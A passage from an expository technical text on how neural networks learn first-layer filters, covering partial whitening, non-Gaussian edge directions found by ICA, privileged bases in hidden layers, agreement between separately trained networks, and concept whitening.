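| Different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained filters responded most strongly to intermediate frequencies and only weakly to the coarsest and finest patterns. The untrained filters had a nearly flat profile. (Any two curves with a single hump in roughly the same place are highly correlated, so a value of 0.8 still allows visible differences between two networks.)

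### Random labels and frozen filters

Chowers and Weiss tested in two ways whether the learned features are sensitive to intermediate frequencies because this helps with recognising objects, and they rejected that explanation. It may seem plausible because lighting affects the coarsest patterns and noise affects the finest.

They trained networks on images with random labels. A network can memorise such labels, but no pattern in the images helps predict them for new images. The profiles were still close to those from training on the true labels, as the table shows.

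They also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. In deep VGG networks, this barely changed training or validation accuracy or loss on CIFAR-10. The later layers apparently compensated for the random filters.

A consistent first layer is weak evidence about what a network needs for classification. The networks learned the same profile even when it was useless for the task, and they performed equally well without it on a real task.

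### How training produces partial whitening

Chowers and Weiss explain the profile with a simplified network. It is linear, with one layer of filters whose outputs it averages over all positions, and gradient descent minimises its squared error. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with every principal component of the patches. If λ is the variance of a component, η the step size and t the number of steps, the sensitivity to that component is proportional to

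(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)/√λ,

apart from a small term that depends on the starting weights.

The numerator is the factor that governed learning speed in the linear model discussed earlier, where high-variance components are learned first. The denominator comes from the small accidental covariances between labels and images that a finite training set contains even when the two are unrelated. Their typical size is proportional to √λ, and the weight that fits such a covariance is the covariance divided by the variance, so it scales as √λ/λ = 1/√λ. The formula doesn't depend on the labels, so it applies equally to true and random ones.

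With very small steps, the numerator becomes 1 − e^(−λt), with t now measuring time. For the two pixels, whose components have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the formula gives:

| Time | Sensitivity to brightness | Sensitivity to contrast | Contrast relative to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 3.16 | 4.36 |

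The last row shows full whitening, where sensitivity is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. At any finite training time, the layer has whitened only the strong components. Its sensitivity peaks where λt is about 1.26 and falls for weaker components, so longer training moves the peak towards finer patterns.

The formula also fits real, nonlinear networks. Its correlation with the measured profiles was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.1 for untrained filters. With the step size fixed, the formula predicts a different curve for each number of steps, and Chowers and Weiss chose the number that best fitted the data.

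Two further experiments tested the explanation by changing the data. In one, the experimenters multiplied a single principal component of every patch by a constant, and the profile changed as the formula predicts. In the other, they made the labels depend on the images by sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten classes according to the strength of one component. When they used the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profile from these labels and the profile from random labels fell to around zero.

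The assumptions are less well supported than the fit. The theorem treats different patches of an image as uncorrelated, but Chowers and Weiss found correlations above 0.5 between pixels ten apart. They support the assumption about labels with plots showing correlations close to zero between each class and each component. But with 50,000 images, chance produces correlations of only about 0.0045, so a real correlation of 0.05 would look small on a plot despite being about eleven times larger than chance would produce.

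The whitening can be measured directly. In the original images, the correlation at a distance of ten pixels was above 0.5. Random filters hardly changed it, because a large set of random filters approximately preserves inner products. Learned filters reduced it to around 0.2, and perfect whitening would reduce it to zero.

### Agreement with the tests on whitened images

These measurements fit the training experiments on whitened images. Kühn and Rosenow whitened only the 100 strongest directions of CIFAR-10 and lost at most a little accuracy, while Wadia and colleagues whitened every direction and lost much more. Similarly, a first layer trained on ordinary photographs evens out the strong components and leaves the faintest ones faint. Torralba and Weiss found a similar preference for intermediate frequencies in networks trained without labels. The measurements match the accuracy results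 only qualitatively, because Kühn and Rosenow used fully connected networks and whitened whole images instead of patches.

The profile does not explain why the ImageNet network of Ramesh and colleagues failed on pictures with the frequencies below 30 cycles removed. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the usual size for such networks, a pattern with 30 cycles repeats every 7.5 pixels, or about once across a filter of 7 by 7 pixels. The filter can detect much finer patterns than this, so the failure must have another cause, such as low contrast or the way later layers combine the filter outputs.

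### What the energy profile leaves out

With the filters as the rows of a matrix W, the profile is

eᵢ² = uᵢᵀWᵀWuᵢ/K.

Mixing the filters with an orthogonal matrix Q changes W to QW but leaves WᵀW unchanged. WᵀW equals Σ⁻¹ for every whitening matrix, so PCA, ZCA and ICA filters for the same patches have identical energy profiles. Yet PCA filters are stripes that cover the whole patch, ZCA filters are spots with surrounds, and ICA filters are short edges. These differences don't appear in the profile because it captures only the second-order part of what a layer has learned.

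Filters in trained convolutional networks often resemble the ICA filters. They look like Gabor filters, which are sinusoids that fade with distance from a central point, and each responds to an edge at one position and orientation. An argument about rotation shows that covariances alone cannot account for such localised filters.

Suppose a fully connected network learns to distinguish two classes of Gaussian images, and each class has the same statistics at every position. Shifting the phase of each frequency by a fixed amount is a rotation that leaves the distribution of each class unchanged. If the network starts from isotropic weights and trains by gradient descent, it is therefore as likely to learn a filter as a phase-shifted version of it. A localised filter needs sinusoids that line up at one point, and most phase shifts spread it across the whole image. Non-Gaussian images with the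 same covariance can make the localised version more likely than the spread-out ones, because edges and other local structures line up the phases.

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) likewise argue that fully connected networks can learn localised filters because of the non-Gaussian local structure of their inputs.

### Finding the most non-Gaussian axes

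Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, used independent component analysis as a simple model of how such filters form. The method first whitens the patches, then looks for the unit vector w along which the whitened patches x are least Gaussian, by finding an extreme value of

E[G(w·x)],

where G is a contrast function, a measure of non-Gaussianity. One choice is G(s) = s⁴ − 3, which gives the excess kurtosis. In practice people prefer functions that grow more slowly, such as −exp(−s²/2), because outliers affect them less. Further axes follow in the same way, each perpendicular to those already found.

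FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, starts from a random direction and repeats the update

w ← E[xG′(w·x)] − E[G″(w·x)]w,

rescaling w to unit length after each step. The earlier pair of independent Laplace variables makes the update easy to follow. With kurtosis as the contrast function, each coordinate of w becomes 12 times its own cube. A vector 30 degrees from one axis starts as (0.87, 0.50). Cubing gives (0.65, 0.125), which is 10.9 degrees from the axis, and the next step brings the angle down to 0.4 degrees. The search has found one of the original variables after two steps.

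### Kurtosis during training

Ricci and colleagues measured whether convolutional networks also turn towards non-Gaussian directions. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet and saved 50 snapshots of the weights from each. They calculated each first-layer filter's responses to randomly chosen patches, scaled the responses to variance 1, and computed their excess kurtosis.

The average was close to zero early in training, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough versions of the Gabor filters appeared during the rise and became sharper later.

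This is direct evidence that the filters' responses become less Gaussian, but the rise in kurtosis may come from partial whitening as well as from filters turning towards edges. Before training, the filters have a flat energy profile, so the broad patterns with the most variance dominate their responses. Training makes the filters less sensitive to those patterns, which partially whitens their responses. In the whitened colour patches from *Natural Image Coding in V1*, even random axes had an excess kurtosis of about 2.7, so partial whitening alone could raise the kurtosis before any filter had turned towards an edge.

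An experimenter could separate these effects by multiplying the learned filters by a random orthogonal matrix Q. The mixed filters would have the same energy profile as the learned ones but no particular orientation in the whitened space. If the learned filters gave much higher kurtosis than the mixed ones, the difference would be due to the choice of axes.

The timing fits the tests on edited images by Belrose and colleagues, in which sensitivity to second-order edits peaked at around 1,024 steps, near when kurtosis began to rise. But the step counts come from different networks, datasets and learning rates. First-layer kurtosis also shows only what the filters respond to, not whether the network's answers depend on it.

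### Edge-like and random directions in photographs

To measure how non-Gaussian the edge directions are, Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on ImageNet patches of several sizes. They then calculated the fourth moment of new patches along the resulting Gabor filters and divided it by the fourth moment along random directions.

Ricci and colleagues compare the result with synthetic data that are Gaussian except in one direction, where they follow a Laplace distribution. The fourth moment is 6 for a Laplace variable and 3 for a Gaussian, so the ratio is 2. For ImageNet patches, the ratio tended towards a value above 2. They caution that the estimate settles slowly as patches get larger, and they plot the ratios without giving a final value.

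Converting a ratio above 2 into the kurtosis along an edge filter requires the fourth moment along random directions, which can be well above 3 in photographs. For the small colour patches in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, the fitted histograms imply fourth moments of about 9 along ICA axes and 5.7 along random ones, a ratio of about 1.6. The two studies prepared their patches differently, but a higher ratio for larger patches would fit Lyu and Simoncelli's finding that kurtosis depends more on direction when pixels are farther apart.

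### How many patches the search needs

Finding edge directions can require a very large number of examples. Ricci and colleagues analysed this search with the spiked cumulant model that Székely and colleagues used, in which white data are Gaussian except along one hidden direction.

In d dimensions, a random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden direction. A FastICA update based on kurtosis cubes this overlap, so the useful part of the first update is about d^(−3/2) in size. Estimating the averages from n examples adds random noise of total length about √(d/n). The useful part exceeds this noise only when n is larger than about d⁴.

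Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA recovers the direction in one step with on the order of d⁴ examples and makes no real progress with d². Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about d³, apart from logarithmic factors. A modified version with a smoothed loss needs only about d², the fewest expected to be enough for any efficient algorithm. But it requires a contrast function suited to the data, which an experimenter usually doesn't know in advance. For d = 50, the dimension in some of their simulations, d² is 2,500 and d⁴ is 6.25 million.

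FastICA learned more easily from photographs than from the synthetic data. On ImageNet patches, it made no progress with 2d examples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d². Ricci and colleagues rule out third-order cumulants as the reason, because the symmetric contrast functions cannot detect them. Heavier tails may help, although FastICA still needed about d⁴ examples when the hidden variable had a Laplace distribution. The strong non-Gaussianity of photographs seems to compensate for FastICA's inefficiency, but the theory does not yet explain how.

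### Preferred axes in hidden layers

In deeper layers, the natural coordinates are the activations of individual units, often called neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks store features, calls a basis like this privileged if something about the layer favors features that line up with the axes. It notes that a privileged basis does not guarantee this alignment.

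Without nonlinear functions between the layers, no basis would be privileged. A network that computes W₂W₁x gives exactly the same output if an orthogonal matrix O rotates its hidden activations and the next layer reverses the rotation:

W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately prevents this. A common one replaces negative values with zero. It leaves the activations (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) unchanged, so the next layer can separate them. Rotating them by 45 degrees first, to the normalised sum and difference, gives (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0). The nonlinearity then maps both to (2.12, 0), and no later layer can separate them.

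Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much this matters in a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the later layers. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network.

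Even after retraining, the rotations reduced accuracy considerably, and the drop was larger for deeper layers. The error was similar to that of a network whose frozen layers had random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also increased the error. The increase was smaller for the first few layers, which fits the finding by Chowers and Weiss that deep networks can do without a trained first layer.

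This experiment concerns a different rotation from the one in the rotated-image tests. The first layer of a fully connected network can undo a rotation of the pixels, but a rotation just before a nonlinearity changes the functions passed to the rest of the network. A network can therefore depend strongly on the axes of its hidden layers even if it does not depend on the axes of its input.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

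If networks have preferred axes, separately trained networks might learn the same ones. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) proposed testing this by matching each unit in one network with a unit, or a group of units, in another. The units have to be matched because their order within a layer is arbitrary.

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks from different random weights, matched their units to maximize total covariance, and recorded the average agreement. The agreement stayed nearly constant as they widened the networks to up to 32 times the original width, and was far below the value of 1 that identical axes would give. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones.

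The comparison with untrained networks may be misleading. Untrained filters respond mostly to the same broad, high-variance patterns, so many of their outputs are correlated whatever their weights. Training partly whitens the first layer and removes some of this shared variation. Agreement could therefore fall even if the trained units detected more similar patterns than the untrained ones.

Earlier work had seemed to show more agreement between networks. Averaging the weights of two wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 can increase error by less than 2% if their units are suitably reordered first. But Brown and colleagues found that width also made averaging less harmful without reordering, and when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks tolerate noise better, so successful averaging is poor evidence that their units match.

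*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reaches a more positive conclusion. It gradually rotates the activations of one network and measures how well they match those of another. For ResNet-20 and VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original axes matched better than chance, even across architectures and datasets.

*Soft Matching Distance* tests whether the original axes match better than rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues measure how close the match is to perfect. Their conclusions are compatible because networks can share a weak preference for certain axes without converging on one basis.

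*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) provides more recent evidence of partial agreement by comparing pairs of language models trained with different random seeds and data orders. Before training, the advantage of the original axes over randomly rotated ones was 0.003, which is not clearly different from zero. It grew most after about 30,000 training steps. The advantage in these models is therefore mostly learned, though image classifiers may differ.

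Brown and colleagues also increased agreement between networks by copying the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, freezing them, and training the rest from new random weights. Agreement in the later layers rose significantly, in ConvNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. Much of the disagreement between ordinary networks may therefore start in the early layers, where many sets of filters work equally well.

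### Concept whitening

An experimenter who wants interpretable axes can instead build them into the network. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) did this in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* by replacing one batch normalisation layer, which gives each unit mean zero and variance 1 but leaves the units correlated. Their replacement fully whitens the activations and then rotates them.

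Whitening does not determine the rotation, so Chen and colleagues chose it using labelled example images for each concept, such as "airplane" or "bed". They gave each concept j an axis q_j and maximised the average activation of that concept's images along q_j, summed over all the concepts, while keeping the axes perpendicular. During training, they held the rotation fixed while the network learned its main task, and after every 20 batches they updated the rotation to align the axes more closely with their concepts.

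The experimenters started with networks already trained on Places365, which contains photographs in 365 scene categories. They took the concepts from MS COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object, and trained each modified network for one more pass through Places365. The results are averages over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, concept whitening |
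|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The change lowered performance by at most 0.6 points. Giving the original networks the same extra pass would make the comparison fairer, since further training alone might have improved them slightly.

This seems to conflict with the finding that retraining cannot undo a random rotation. However, Brown and colleagues froze the rotated layer, whereas Chen and colleagues kept training the layers before and after the rotation, so the earlier layers could adapt their features to the new axes. Chen and colleagues also changed only one layer at a time and used a rotation adjusted by training instead of a random one.

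### How pure the concept axes are

Chen and colleagues tested whether different concepts occupy different directions, using the cosine between the activations of two images. They divided the average cosine for images of different concepts by the average for images of the same concept. In a standard ResNet-18 this ratio was 0.94, so the activations for different concepts were almost as similar in direction as those for the same concept. With concept whitening, the ratio was 0.35. Adding a loss that trained a standard network to distinguish the concepts reduced the ratio only to 0.85, even though the network kept information about the concepts.

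Part of the change in angles occurs because whitening makes activations more nearly perpendicular whatever they represent, as it does for whole images. The average cosine between different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Together with the ratios, this suggests that the average cosine within a concept also fell, from roughly 0.8 to 0.14. The lower ratio is therefore better evidence of separation than the small cosine.

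To measure purity, the experimenters ranked new images by their activation along a concept's axis and computed the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the concept ranks above a randomly chosen image of something else. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect axis gives 1. For 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than both the best single filter in a standard network and the directions that two other methods, TCAV and IBD, found in standard networks after training.

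An axis labeled with a concept may not represent the whole concept. In the second layer of ResNet-18, the images with the highest activation on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background, while in the sixteenth layer they showed airplanes. An image of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but lower in deeper ones.

Concept whitening therefore imposes an interpretable basis rather than discovering one the network already had. The experimenter chooses the concepts, and different concepts would give different axes for the same network and task. Whitening also forces the axes to be uncorrelated across the images, even though some concepts, such as airplanes and skies, often appear together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be too strict and suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes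 that can remain correlated.

### Whitened transformer features

Whitening a hidden layer's activations leaves their higher-order structure, just as whitening an image does. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) used whitened activations to test a theory of learning speed that assumes white Gaussian inputs. They passed cifar5m images through a pretrained vision transformer, whitened the resulting features, and trained a linear classifier on them.

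In the main test, another linear classifier generated the labels. The error fell consistently with the theory, which predicts that it eventually decreases as the inverse cube root of training time. With the real class labels, the error levelled off much earlier. Kühn and colleagues suggest that noisy labels, overlapping classes or a mismatch between the linear model and the task could explain this.

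They describe the whitened features as still non-Gaussian, as expected after an invertible linear map. The learning curves do not show how strongly non-Gaussian the features are, because a linear classifier receives only weighted sums of many features, and such sums can be nearly Gaussian even when the individual features are not. An experimenter could measure this by comparing the kurtosis of the whitened features along ICA axes with their kurtosis along random axes, as Ricci and colleagues did for image patches.

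Whitening hidden features also removes different information than whitening pixels does. If a layer squares its inputs, the covariances of its activations are fourth-order statistics of the inputs. In the earlier example of the rotated Laplace pair, the squares would still covary after whitening the inputs, but whitening the squared activations would remove that covariance.
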